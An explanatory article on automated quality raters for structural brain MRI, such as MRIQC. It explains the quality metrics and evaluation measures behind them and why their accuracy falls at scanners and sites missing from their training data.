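# Automated quality control of medical images: why learned quality raters become unreliable at new sites and scanners

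## What does an automated quality rater do?

Automated quality control of medical images uses software to decide whether a scan is good enough for diagnosis or research. In the older method, an expert inspects each scan and discards those that are too blurred, too noisy or otherwise damaged. This works for fifty scans, but research collections now contain thousands and sometimes tens of thousands, and the experts get tired and do not always agree with one another. Researchers have therefore built quality raters, which are programs that learn from scans experts have labelled "accept" or "reject" and then label new scans in the same way.

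Much of the work on such raters concerns structural MRI of the brain, which shows its anatomy. A rater can agree well with experts on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training examples, but much less well on scans from elsewhere. This problem appeared early in the MRI work and has persisted. Understanding it requires knowing what goes wrong in a scan and what the software measures.

### What spoils a scan

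An MRI scanner puts the body in a strong magnetic field, tips the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat with radio pulses, and builds an image from the faint signal the nuclei emit. The brightness of each tissue depends on the magnet and on the timing and angle of the pulses, which differ between hospitals. In a T1-weighted scan, the standard kind for brain anatomy, white matter (the brain's wiring) is bright, grey matter (mostly the folded outer sheet, or cortex) is darker, and the fluid around them is darkest.

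Such a scan takes minutes, and each measurement contributes to the whole image. A nod of the head halfway through therefore spreads ripples and faint displaced copies, called ghosts, across the image and often into the air around the head. Random noise makes the image grainy, like a photograph taken in poor light. Uneven brightness makes the same tissue look lighter on one side of the head than on the other.

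*Automated Quality Assessment of Structural Magnetic Resonance Brain Images* (Pizarro, Cheng et al., 2016) describes three faults that recurred in an archive of 1,457 brain scans. Eye movement leaves a rippled pattern in the brain behind the eye sockets. Head movement can produce a broad wave, a ghost of the bright fat around the skull, across the top of the brain. If the scanned area is smaller than the head, the nose wraps around and appears over the back of the brain. About half the scans (746) had at least one of these faults, but the investigators judged only 190 unusable. An automated rater must therefore learn both to detect a fault and to judge how much of it experts will tolerate.

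Scan settings also affect how much eye movement damages an image. Signal from moving eyes spills along the phase-encoding axis, which the scanning protocol sets. Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017) point out in *MRIQC* that when this axis runs from front to back, the spillover hits the lower part of the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain. The same eye movement does much less harm when the axis runs from left to right.

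### From scan to verdict

MRIQC, the free program that Esteban and colleagues released with their paper, is an example of a rater that works through metrics. It first processes the image lightly, evening out gradual drifts in brightness across the image, finding the outline of the head, and marking what lies outside as air. It then labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in the brain as grey matter, white matter or fluid. It needs these maps, or masks, because many of the later calculations compare one region with another.

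MRIQC computes 14 kinds of image quality metric from the scan and its masks. Several yield a separate value for each tissue, so the result is 64 numbers. Some measure noise, some measure blur or ghosting, and others are simple statistics such as the average brightness of white matter.

A random forest then scores the scan. The forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the contrast is below a certain value or the noise in the air is above one. During training, the software picks the questions and their cut-points to separate the scans experts accepted from those they rejected. Each tree trains on a somewhat different sample, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest combines their results into a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when more trees classify the scan as one to reject. MRIQC rejects any scan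 that scores above a decision threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

The trees' cut-points are learned from the training scans and are in the same units as the metrics. Whether they suit another scanner depends on the values the metrics take there.

### Four metrics in detail

The MRIQC documentation page *IQMs for structural images* gives the formulas. G and W are the average brightness of grey and white matter, g and w are the spread (standard deviation) of brightness within each, and a is the spread in the surrounding air.

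**Contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR)** measures how clearly the two tissues stand apart, given the noise:

CNR = |G − W| / √(a² + g² + w²)

A low CNR indicates poor image quality. In an invented scan, white matter averages 100 and grey matter 70, with spreads of 6 and 8, and the spread in the air is 2. The CNR is 30/√104, or about 2.9. If the patient moves, so that the averages shift to 97 and 73 and the spreads grow to 10, 12 and 5, the CNR falls to about 1.5.

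**Coefficient of joint variation (CJV)** turns the comparison upside down and leaves out the air:

CJV = (g + w) / |G − W|

A high CJV indicates a poor image. CJV is 14/30, about 0.47, for the still scan and 22/24, about 0.92, for the scan with movement. Strongly uneven brightness also raises CJV, because it widens the spread of values within each tissue.

A third scan comes from a hospital whose pulse timing produces less contrast. The patient lies still and the spreads are the same as in the first scan, but white matter averages 100 and grey matter 80. The CNR is about 2.0 and the CJV 0.70, both shifted well toward the values of the spoiled scan. A tree that learned to lower its rating when the CNR is below 2.5 would mark down every scan from this hospital, good or bad.

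**Entropy-focus criterion (EFC)** measures how widely the image's brightness is scattered over its voxels. If xⱼ is the brightness of voxel j and R = √(Σxⱼ²), then

E = −Σ (xⱼ/R) ln(xⱼ/R)

and EFC is E divided by the largest value it can take for an image of that size. If all the brightness sits in one voxel, EFC is 0. If all voxels are equally bright, it is 1. A sharp scan has a bright head and black air, while ghosting and blurring leak signal into places that ought to be dark, so a high value is bad. But framing matters as well. A scan that fits tightly around the head has less black air in it, and its EFC rises though nothing went wrong.

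**QI2** is computed only from the air around the head. *Automatic quality assessment in structural brain magnetic resonance imaging* (Mortamet, Bernstein and colleagues, 2009) introduced it along with a related index, QI1. Both rely on the observation that most artifacts spread beyond the head, into a region that filled about 40% of the volume of the study's scans. Air gives off no signal, so the scanner should record only noise there, and that noise follows a known statistical curve whose shape depends on the number of receiving coils. QI1 is the share of air voxels that belong to connected bright clusters, which random noise rarely forms. To compute QI2, the software removes those clusters, fits the theoretical curve to the remaining voxels and measures the misfit, above all at the bright end. The 2009 version of QI2 also includes QI1, whereas MRIQC uses the misfit alone. In both versions,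 a higher value means worse quality.

QI2 misses faults that don't appear in the air around the head, such as a nose that has wrapped onto the brain. Some clean scans also fail its noise fit, because parallel imaging (a way of speeding up the scan with several coils) and some built-in brightness corrections change the noise curve. Dahnke, Kalc and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentation-based quality control of structural MRI using the CAT12 toolbox*, compute their metrics from brain tissue alone, partly because anonymisation can alter the background of a scan.

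For each of these metrics, the direction that indicates worse quality is the same everywhere, but the normal value varies. *Development of reference Image Quality Metrics for quantitative MRI research using MRIQC* reports that the literature contains no standard reference ranges.

### Raters that read the image directly

A neural network takes the brightness of each voxel as input instead of the list of metrics. These values pass through many layers of small filters, which training adjusts until the output matches the labels. *BrainQCNet* is one such network for brain scans. A network can respond to a local fault that nobody thought to write a formula for, whereas, as Pizarro and colleagues note, a metric averaged over the whole volume gives the same value wherever the fault lies. But nobody chooses the features the network learns. If one scanner produced most of the bad scans in the training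 data, the network can learn to respond to the texture of that scanner's images as easily as to ghosting.

### Sites, and how to score a rater

In this field, a *site* is a place with its own scanner and settings, so two scanners in one hospital count as two sites. An *unseen site* is one that supplied no scans for training. A *site effect* is a difference in images or metrics that comes from the scanner and its settings, not from the quality of the individual scan, like the low contrast of the third hospital above. *Distribution shift* is a broader term for any difference between a rater's training data and the data it later rates, including a change in patients, such as from adults to small children.

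How much sites differ depends on the study. UK Biobank, a large British health study, scans at three centres with identical equipment. ENIGMA, a consortium that pools brain scans from around the world, has to combine data from scanners with different manufacturers, magnet strengths, coils and software versions (Zugman, Harrewijn and colleagues, 2020, *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*).

Researchers test a rater by comparing its decisions with expert ratings. In an invented set of 100 scans, experts rejected 20 and accepted 80.

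| Rater's score | Experts rejected | Experts accepted | Rater's decision (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2 | 50 | accept |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4 | 22 | accept |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 6 | 6 | reject |
| 0.75 to 1 | 8 | 2 | reject |

*Sensitivity* is the share of expert-rejected scans that the rater also rejects, here 14 of 20, or 70%. *Specificity* is the share of expert-accepted scans that it also accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 86 of 100. This makes the rater look better than it is, because a program that accepted every scan would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 80% for the rater and 50% for the program that accepts everything.

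*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance in another way. The rater rejects 22 scans and the experts 20, so if the two decided independently, they would agree on about 67 scans in 100 (0.22 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.668). Kappa divides the agreement above this chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it. Here that is (0.86 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Researchers also use kappa to compare two experts, whose agreement is often moderate.

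The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad scan scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one bad and one good scan. With ties counted this way, the bad scan scores worse in 1,376 of them, so the AUC is 1,376 / 1,600 = 0.86.

The AUC can mislead because it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose a new scanner lowers all the scores without changing their order, so that the third row falls below 0.5. The AUC is still 0.86, but the rater now catches 8 of the 20 bad scans, a sensitivity of 40%.

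### What each mistake costs

Head movement makes the cortex look thinner than it is, so a bad scan that slips through can bias a study as well as add noise. In *Bias in Structural MRI Correlates of Delay Discounting due to Head Motion*, Read‐Tannock, Reid and colleagues (2026) found this bias across much of the cortex in data from 1,096 young adults. They estimated movement from other scans of the same people because the project that collected the data had not released direct measurements. Earlier studies had linked a thin cortex to delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. But people who discount steeply also move more in the scanner, so movement may account for some of that link.

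Scans of children are harder to check. Joshua Roffman's team inspected 11,263 scans of nine- and ten-year-olds by eye and found 55.1% to be of suboptimal quality (*Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development*, 2025). According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the data had already been through a standard automated quality check. The suboptimal scans gave biased values for cortical thickness and surface area, which produced false associations with clinical measures and hid real ones. Quality control can also change the apparent course of development. *Best Practices in Structural Neuroimaging of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cites a study in which a curved pattern of cortical thickness between the ages of 5 and 22 disappeared under stricter checks.

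When a rater refuses a good scan, the scan has to be repeated if the person is still in the scanner, and otherwise the study loses a participant. Good scans usually far outnumber bad ones, so even a small error rate on good scans leads to many wrong refusals. At the cut-off Mortamet and colleagues chose for QI1, their method caught 47 of 54 bad scans but also refused 88 of the 695 that the expert had passed, so nearly two in three of its refusals were wrong.

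The losses can also affect some groups more than others. Head movement is a stable trait, and Read‐Tannock and colleagues note that it is more pronounced in people with schizophrenia or Parkinsonism. In a study of either condition, a strict rater will tend to keep the patients who can lie still, and they may not be typical. Many scans of young people fail even careful human checks. *Trajectories of cortical surface area and cortical volume maturation*, which followed participants aged 4.9 to 22.3, kept 753 of 954 scans after visual checks, a loss of about a fifth. Any good scans that an automated rater rejected by mistake would add to these losses.

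### Early attempts

Automatic quality measures for brain MRI go back to at least 2006, when two researchers computed 239 metrics on 1,001 images and showed that some of them could tell clean images from artificially distorted ones. In 2009, Mortamet and colleagues used a fixed cut-off for each index to accept or reject scans. The cut-off for QI1 rejected a scan if artifacts affected more than about 0.5% of the air. On 749 scans from 36 sites, the AUC was about 0.93. They defined sensitivity for accepted scans; with the definitions given above, the QI1 cut-off had a sensitivity and a specificity of 87% each. They called the cut-offs "universal" and saw every reason to expect similar results on other manufacturers' machines, but all 36 scanners were Siemens models in one research project, and they used the same 749 scans to set the cut-offs and to measure their success. Esteban and colleagues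 later argued that the cut-offs were unlikely to hold outside that project because protocols and scanners vary so much, though they did not test this.

By 2016, trained classifiers had replaced the fixed cut-off. Pizarro and colleagues used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups using several metrics together. Their best version used three metrics, each aimed at a common fault, and reached about 80% accuracy, 70.1% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity on test sets with equal numbers of usable and unusable scans. In the full archive, where 87% of scans were usable, the same error rates would give about 86% accuracy, slightly less than accepting every scan would. All 1,457 scans came from a single site with constant settings, so the normal value of each metric was the same in testing as in training.

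## How much accuracy is lost at a site the rater has never seen?

The classifier from Pizarro and colleagues reached 80% accuracy at their single site, but that is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. In tests that cover new sites, the AUC usually falls from between 0.8 and 0.9 at familiar sites to about 0.7 at unseen ones, and balanced accuracy falls by roughly ten points or more. The main problem with MRIQC, the best-studied rater, is low sensitivity to bad scans. At a new site it still accepts nearly all the good scans, but it often accepts more than half of the bad ones too.

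Esteban and colleagues framed the problem with an experiment they ran when they introduced MRIQC in 2017. That work is now dated, because the software has gone through many versions and the team also released a classifier whose training data included the 2017 test scans. But other groups have since repeated the experiment in several forms, and their results are close to the original ones.

### The 2017 experiment

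Esteban and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a classifier using image quality metrics could predict an expert's ratings of scans from datasets it was not trained on. They trained the classifier on ABIDE, a public collection assembled for autism research, with 1,102 scans from 17 sites, scanners from three manufacturers, and participants aged 6 to 64. For the final test they set aside a separate collection, DS030, which has 265 scans from two scanners of healthy adults and adults with ADHD, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

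Two experts labelled each scan "exclude", "doubtful" or "accept" after watching a looping animation of about 20 seconds that showed the head slice by slice, with the computed borders of the cortex drawn in. Both "doubtful" and "accept" counted as good, which gave DS030 190 good scans and 75 bad ones. Of the 190 good scans, 145 were labelled "doubtful", so the learned rater mostly had to tell bad scans from doubtful ones, which is harder than telling bad scans from clean ones.

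The team first had to decide how to test a rater. They then compared a random forest with two kinds of support vector machine, and the random forest did best.

### Why a random split flatters a rater

The usual way to estimate a rater's accuracy is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the scans, divide them into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. No scan is in both the training and test sets, but the two sets share sites. Because the scans were shuffled, nearly every test scan comes from a scanner that also supplied training scans.

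In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers hold back all the scans from one site, train the rater on the other sites, test it on the one held back, and repeat this for every site. Esteban and colleagues tried both methods on ABIDE. After each one, they trained the rater on all of ABIDE and tested it on DS030.

| How ABIDE was divided for testing | AUC in ABIDE | Accuracy in ABIDE | AUC on DS030 | Accuracy on DS030 |
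|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random parts | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 84% ± 4 | 0.68 | 76% |
| One whole site at a time | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 76% ± 17 | 0.68 | 76% |

The DS030 columns are the same in both rows because the choice of test changed only the forecast, not the rater's performance at a new site. The forecast AUC was 0.19 too high with random parts and 0.03 too high with whole sites. The ± figures also differ a great deal. Each random part mixes data from all 17 sites, so the ten results are similar and don't show how much the sites differ.

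An invented example shows where the extra score can come from. Hospital A scans restless children, and experts reject 60 of its 100 scans. Hospital B scans calm adults, and experts reject 10 of its 100. A program that can only recognise the hospital, and rejects every scan from A, makes 60 correct decisions at A and 90 at B. Its accuracy is 75%, against 65% for accepting everything, and its AUC is about 0.77. A random split would give about the same figures, because the test scans also come from A and B, but the program has learned nothing about image quality and would be useless at a third hospital.

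Real raters can learn milder versions of the same shortcut. They can also learn facts about each training site, such as its normal noise level, that don't hold at other sites.

The shortcut works only if a scan's site can be inferred from the scan itself, and for ABIDE it can. *Learning brain MRI quality control* (Reguig, Chupin and colleagues, 2022) grouped scans by their MRIQC metrics alone, then measured how well the groups matched the real sites, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). ABIDE scored about 0.5, while CATI, a large French collection whose organisers had tried to standardise scan settings, scored about 0.17. Sites are even easier to identify from the images than from the metrics. In *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026), a neural network identified the ABIDE site from a single slice of the head with a balanced accuracy of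 0.95, where guessing among the 16 possible answers would give about 0.06.

The same problem occurs in other parts of medicine, including the classification of heart recordings. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) explains that random splitting can be expected to overstate performance on a new source. Leaving out whole sources tends to understate it slightly, because each test rater trains on one source fewer than the final rater will. Adding more folds can't remove that error, since each new fold would need a new source.

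*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example in which a classifier gets 93.0% of 600 decisions right when the test mixes three centres. When each centre is left out in turn, accuracy averages 76.7%, with 89%, 80% and 61% at the three centres. According to the guide, even this doesn't prove anything about a fourth centre, because it measures only the differences among these three. The average is also a poor estimate of accuracy at any one of them.

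### What an accuracy of 76% hides

For the final test, Esteban and colleagues searched 512 combinations of settings and used the best one to train a model on all of ABIDE. On DS030, the model had an AUC of 0.71 and an accuracy of 76%.

| | Rater accepted | Rater rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepted | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Expert rejected | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| Total | 234 | 31 | 265 |

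The rater classified 201 of the 265 scans correctly (180 good scans accepted and 21 bad scans rejected), an accuracy of 75.8%. Accepting every scan would give 190 correct decisions, or 71.7%. The rater therefore got only 11 more scans right, because it correctly rejected 21 bad scans but wrongly rejected 10 good ones.

The rater correctly passed 180 of 190 good scans (95% specificity) but caught 21 of 75 bad ones (28% sensitivity). Overall accuracy does not reflect this gap because good scans outnumber bad ones by more than two to one. Balanced accuracy is 61%.

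Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, leads to a similar conclusion. The rater rejected 11.7% of the scans and the expert 28.3%, so they would agree by chance on 0.117 × 0.283 + 0.883 × 0.717, or 66.6% of scans. They actually agreed on 75.8%, so kappa is (0.758 − 0.666)/(1 − 0.666), or about 0.28. The study's two experts reached a kappa of 0.51 with each other on 100 ABIDE scans that both had rated.

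Using the rater to clean up the DS030 dataset would improve it only slightly. Before the check, 28% of the scans were bad. Of the 234 scans the rater accepted, 54 (23%) were bad, and it also rejected ten good scans.

The rater had still learned something. The team shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that a result this good would hardly ever arise by chance (p = 0.001). But a rater can beat chance and still be unreliable, and some readers have made too much of the 76%. *BrainQCNet* describes MRIQC as reliable, citing the 76% figures, and then uses MRIQC's ratings of 799 scans from a second ABIDE collection as the "ground truth" for evaluating a neural network. If MRIQC's sensitivity there was close to 28%, it missed most of the bad scans, and a network that correctly flagged them would have had those correct answers counted as errors.

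### The ghost in the test set

To explain the low sensitivity, Esteban and colleagues looked at the scans that the rater had accepted and the expert had rejected. They found that about 18% of the DS030 images had a kind of ghost that appeared in none of the training images. The expert had rejected most of these scans, accepting only a few in which the ghost did not touch the cortex.

Removing the ghosted images and running the same classifier on the rest raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.83, accuracy from 76% to 87%, and sensitivity from 0.28 to 0.46.

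The rise in accuracy is the least informative of the three. Most of the scans removed with the ghosts were bad, so a program that accepts every scan would also become more accurate. If 40 of the roughly 48 removed images were bad, 35 of the remaining 217 would be bad, and accepting everything would be right 84% of the time. The rater would then be about three points more accurate than that, a slightly smaller lead than before. The AUC and the sensitivity do not depend on the share of bad scans in this way, and their rise shows that the ghost accounted for a good part of the failure. Under the same assumption, the rater caught about 16 of the 35 bad scans without the ghost but only about 5 of the 40 with it.

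Esteban and colleagues wrote that the ghost, a systematic fault, made DS030 an unrepresentative test set. But they also thought it likely that many sites have their own peculiar artifacts that ABIDE does not contain, and that one could easily find new data that confuse the classifier by looking for such artifacts.

The second argument seems stronger for anyone about to use a rater at a new hospital. The team had not picked DS030 for its faults. Both of its scanners were the same Siemens model that four of the 17 ABIDE sites had used, and the main timing settings were nearly identical to those of ABIDE's largest site. A user could not have known from this description that a fifth of the images had a fault the rater did not recognise. DS030 shows that this can happen, but it is one collection from two scanners, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new site brings a problem of this size.

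Even with the ghosted scans removed, the rater missed more than half of the bad scans. When the team measured sensitivity on ABIDE with whole sites left out, they got almost the same value, 0.48 ± 0.3. So a sensitivity a little under a half seems to be normal for this rater at an unseen site, and the ghost lowered it further.

Many of the wrongly classified DS030 scans had scores just below the default threshold of 0.5, and the team suggested that new sites could rate a small sample of their scans by hand and adjust the threshold to match. This would help if the rater ranks scans correctly, but would do much less for faulty scans that it scores as normal.

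### How much one new site differs from the next

The main estimate of accuracy at unseen sites was 76% ± 13% (standard deviation across the 17 left-out sites). The random forest got 89% of decisions right at the best site and 38% at the worst, where its AUC was 0.49, about chance level.

Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to which sites had gone well. At one site it was 82% while the AUC was 0.38, meaning that bad scans tended to get better scores than good ones. A rater can have high accuracy despite a low AUC if few scans are bad and it accepts nearly all of them. The support vector machines were even more erratic. At one site, one version had an accuracy of 5% and the other 95%, as would happen if nearly all the scans were good and one version rejected everything while the other accepted everything.

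Some of this spread is noise, because the sites vary in size and those with only a handful of bad scans give very rough estimates of sensitivity. But a hospital that adopts the tool gets the result for its own scanner, not the average, and it can't tell in advance where in the range that result will fall.

Esteban and colleagues concluded that the part of their hypothesis about generalising to new sites was "only weakly confirmed at best". They attributed this to site effects and inconsistent expert labels. MRIQC already included steps to reduce site effects, such as rescaling each metric within its site and removing the metrics that best identified the site. The researchers judged that these steps had helped but had not solved the problem.

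Inconsistent labels are as plausible a cause of lost accuracy at new sites as scanner differences. In an early version of the study, one expert rated ABIDE and another rated DS030 under a different protocol. Leave-one-site-out accuracy within ABIDE was about 89%, but accuracy on DS030 was only about 73%. Leave-one-site-out testing overestimated accuracy on DS030 because all 17 ABIDE sites shared the same expert and protocol, so holding out a site tested only the effect of a change of scanner. In 2018, three of the researchers reported that accuracy on data from outside the training set improved by about 10% after they revised the step that turns three labels into two. The scanners had not changed, so some of the apparent loss at new sites must have come from how people had labelled the scans.

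### Later tests

Reguig and colleagues retrained a later version of MRIQC on ABIDE and tested it on far more data. Its AUC was 0.96 on the ABIDE scans, but this measures only how well the random forest fit its own training examples. The AUC was 0.71 on DS030, the same as in 2017, and 0.66 on 2,737 CATI scans from 60 French sites.

The same team also trained MRIQC on other scans from those 60 sites. That rater scored 0.81 on the 2,737 test scans, compared with 0.66 for the one that hadn't trained on the sites. This is about as direct a measure of the loss as the literature offers, since only the training data differed. The gap can't be put down to scanner differences alone, though, because the CATI experts worked to a different protocol from the ABIDE experts, the French patients were older and had a range of diseases, and the CATI training set was nearly four times as large. All of these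 factors can affect a rater at a new site, but they have different remedies.

Older people's scans are hard for MRIQC to rate because ABIDE participants were mostly young. In *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025) applied the ready-made MRIQC classifier to 2,438 scans of people with an average age of 71, some with dementia or Parkinson's disease. They divided the scans into 11 groups, which they treated as sites, and balanced accuracy averaged 67.5% ± 11.5 across the groups. Kappa against the visual ratings was 0.30 over all the scans, close to the 0.28 calculated from the 2017 table.

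A new classifier, trained on the metrics of MRIQC and CAT12 together, reached a balanced accuracy of 87.7% when training and test scans came from the same mix of sites, and 78.2% ± 8.3 when it was tested on each site in turn after training on the others. So a rater trained on the kind of patient it will rate does better than a ready-made one, but its balanced accuracy still falls by nearly ten percentage points at a new site.

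Even the 78.2% may be somewhat too high. For the main leave-one-site-out runs, Bhalerao and colleagues reused the settings and metric ranking that had worked best on the mixed data, which included scans from the left-out site. They also reran the test from scratch and reported the results in a supplement. The site-by-site figures are also fragile. One of the 11 groups had a single bad scan among 62, so its sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%, and that one scan could change its balanced accuracy by 50 points.

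The largest loss comes from a later study of ABIDE, *Quality assessment of brain structural MR images* (Kaur, Thornton and colleagues, 2026), which ran the published MRIQC code unchanged on 1,098 scans with the 2017 labels. On new scans from sites in the training data, MRIQC had an accuracy of 85%, a sensitivity of 75% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. When whole sites were left out of training, its balanced accuracy was no higher than 0.76 at any of the 17 sites. An earlier conference abstract, *Quality assessment of MR images* (Kaur, Thornton and colleagues, 2024), reports what appears to be the same comparison and gives the metric-based method an average balanced accuracy of 0.54 ± 0.12, barely above the 0.5 of a program that accepts every scan. Neural networks also lose accuracy at new sites. *Attention-Gated Convolutional Networks for Scanner-Agnostic Quality Assessment* (2026) reports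 a network with an accuracy of 99% at the sites it had trained on and 76% across the 17 ABIDE sites, which were new to it.

The pattern of errors in the 2026 comparison matches the 2017 table. MRIQC got more than 55% of decisions right at 16 of the 17 left-out sites, but it caught more than half of the bad scans at only six. Kaur and colleagues describe this as a bias towards calling images good. MRIQC did best at sites where most scans were good and was erratic where many were bad, which is where a study most needs quality control.

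## What goes wrong when the scanner, the protocol or the patients change?

A rater can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the scanner shifts the quality metrics, because earlier processing has erased the air around the head from the image, or because the patients move more than the volunteers in the training data. These problems often occur together, but they have different mechanisms, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

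### The metrics move but the quality does not

Real scanners shift metrics in the same way as the invented low-contrast hospital in the earlier CNR example. A stronger magnet can improve one metric and worsen another. Signal grows with magnet strength, so a 3-tesla scanner gives roughly twice the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1.5-tesla one, but brightness is less even at high field. Dahnke and colleagues left unevenness out of the overall CAT12 rating partly because including it lowered the ratings of high-field scans that the software processed well.

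Voxel size also affects MRIQC's blur metric, which is measured in voxels rather than millimetres. A blur 3 mm wide covers 3 voxels in a scan with 1 mm voxels and 3.75 voxels in a scan with 0.8 mm voxels, so the finer scan scores worse although it is just as sharp. Even the same image can give different values in different versions of MRIQC, because some processing steps have changed.

These causes are hard to separate because a hospital that replaces its scanner usually changes the coil, the software and the protocol as well. In *Analysis of Factors Affecting Quality in Structural Magnetic Resonance Images*, Raoul, Benedyk and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them using 2,779 scans of 1,473 people at Heidelberg University's Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim. The scans were taken with two scanners, two head coils (32 and 64 channels), four software versions and five protocols.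 They scored each scan with CAT12's image quality rating, which combines noise, uneven brightness and resolution and runs from 0.5 (best) to 10.5 (worst).

Only voxel size made much difference. Scans with 1 mm voxels averaged 1.84, and scans with 0.8 mm voxels averaged 1.49. With the scanner, coil and protocol held constant, scans made with one software version scored 0.003 worse than scans made with its predecessor. Scans from one protocol scored 0.003 to 0.005 worse than scans from the others. The two scanners differed by 0.001, as did the two coils, and neither difference was significant once the team left out that protocol. With thousands of scans, even a difference far too small to change a verdict can be statistically significant.

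The voxel-size gap is about a third of a CAT12 letter grade, roughly the step from C to C minus. That could change whether a scan is accepted, since Bhalerao and colleagues rejected every scan that CAT12 rated C minus or below. Dahnke and colleagues report that light movement lowers the toolbox's newer rating by about half a grade, and obvious movement lowers it by a full grade. Part of the voxel-size gap arises because the rating includes resolution. Experts do not usually reject a scan for having ordinary 1 mm voxels, even though it is fair to call the finer scan better.

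The small effects of scanner, coil and software offer only limited reassurance, because both machines were 3-tesla Siemens models in one institute. Other studies had found a better signal with the 64-channel coil, but they used fourfold acceleration, while the Mannheim scans used twofold. Raoul and colleagues also cite a study of 1,073 scans from 90 scanners in which hardware and protocol clearly affected noise and contrast, and another in which a software update alone raised the signal-to-noise ratio of white matter by 24%. A composite rating can also hold steady while its component metrics change in opposite directions, and those changes could affect MRIQC's classifier, which uses the separate metrics.

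Differences between manufacturers are probably larger than any in Mannheim. *DSMRI* (Kushol, Wilman and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that scanned the same people on different scanners. Manufacturer had the largest effect on grey matter volume, followed by scanner model, but the study did not measure image quality. The paper's own tool uses CNR, CJV, EFC and similar measures to estimate how much scans differ between imaging centres.

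### Background metrics lose their meaning

In the classifier that Esteban and colleagues tested on DS030, the software kept 50 of the 64 metrics. The most important was QI2, which depends entirely on the air around the head, followed by other statistics of the air and of white matter. Anything that changes how the air appears in the image can therefore change the classifier's result, even if the brain looks the same.

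The extreme case is a skull-stripped scan, from which software has removed everything but the brain. According to the MRIQC documentation, when there is no air left to measure, the program sets QI1 and FBER to −1 and most of the background statistics to zero. FBER is the ratio of signal energy inside the head to energy outside it. A decision tree treats these placeholders as ordinary numbers. Low QI1 and high FBER indicate good quality, so −1 falls on the good side of any cut-point for QI1 and on the bad side for FBER.

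MRIQC also replaces the spread of brightness in the air with a value computed from the spreads in the tissues. If that value goes into the CNR formula, the CNR of the still scan from the earlier example, with spreads of 8 in grey matter and 6 in white, drops from 2.9 to 2.1 or lower. Esteban and colleagues found one skull-stripped scan in ABIDE and left it out.

Resampling, a milder change, computes new voxel values by blending neighbouring ones, which smooths the noise in the air as well as in the brain. The ABIDE scans were resampled before release, and Esteban and colleagues list this among the limitations of their training data. If a rater is trained on slightly smoothed images, an untouched scan from a new hospital may fall outside the range of its training data for that reason alone.

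Some sequences also produce an unusual background by design. MP2RAGE, a newer T1-weighted sequence, combines two images from the same scan into one, which cancels much of the uneven brightness. Neither image has any real signal in the air, so combining them turns faint noise there into "salt-and-pepper" speckle. If the speckle raised the spread in the air from 2 to 30, the CNR of the same still scan would fall from 2.9 to about 0.95. Some sites use a version that suppresses the speckle, so scans from two hospitals that use the same sequence can have very different backgrounds.

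Face removal seems to affect automated quality measures very little. Researchers delete the face from a scan before they share it, usually by setting the voxels around it to zero, so that nobody can recognise the participant. Provins, Savary and colleagues (2025), in *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment*, ran MRIQC on 579 scans from three London sites, with and without faces. Removal affected the human raters' assessments. According to the preprint, *Defacing biases visual quality assessments of structural MRI*, the effect on the metrics was significant only when the team standardised them within each site, and even then it was minimal (a partial eta squared of 0.0047, or about half a percent of the variance). Raoul and colleagues compared 190 scans before and after face removal and found no significant change in CAT12's rating.

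The region of air that MRIQC measures probably explains part of this. According to an MRIQC report on G-Node, a data service for neuroscience, some of the metrics use a region called the "hat mask". It leaves out the air around the face because eye movement adds noise there, so removing the face deletes little of what these metrics measure.

The choice of tool may explain the rest. Provins and colleagues used PyDeface, partly because an earlier study of 30 people had found that every face-removal tool tested changed some MRIQC metrics and that PyDeface had the smallest effect. The Mannheim team used a tool designed to remove as little as possible. A collection processed with a cruder tool may not be equally safe. Other brain-analysis software is more fragile. In a study that Provins and colleagues cite, automated workflows failed on 19% of scans without faces and on 2% of intact ones.

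Computing a background metric sometimes crashes the program. In the NeuroStars forum thread *MRIQC crashes for some participants on ComputeQI2*, a researcher with 167 participants reports that MRIQC crashed on a few normal-looking scans while computing QI2. The likely cause was that the scanner had recorded those images at a steep angle. A crash does less harm than a −1 that passes unnoticed through the decision trees.

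### A new kind of artifact appears

A random forest can use only the distinctions that separated good scans from bad ones in training. If scans from a new site have a fault that was absent from the training data, no tree has learned to detect it, and the forest scores those scans like the training scans with the most similar metrics. The ghost in DS030 is the clearest known case.

Such faults often come from local equipment or local patients. Esteban and colleagues mention wrap-around artifacts from the headsets that participants wear in the scanner. In another NeuroStars thread, *MRIQC background and suscptibility artefacts*, a researcher asks whether any MRIQC metric would be sensitive to the artifacts caused by metal screws and plates in their patients' heads. Metal distorts the magnetic field, so nearby tissue looks warped or disappears from the image. Research studies often exclude people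 with metal implants, so the training data for a rater trained on research volunteers may not include this fault.

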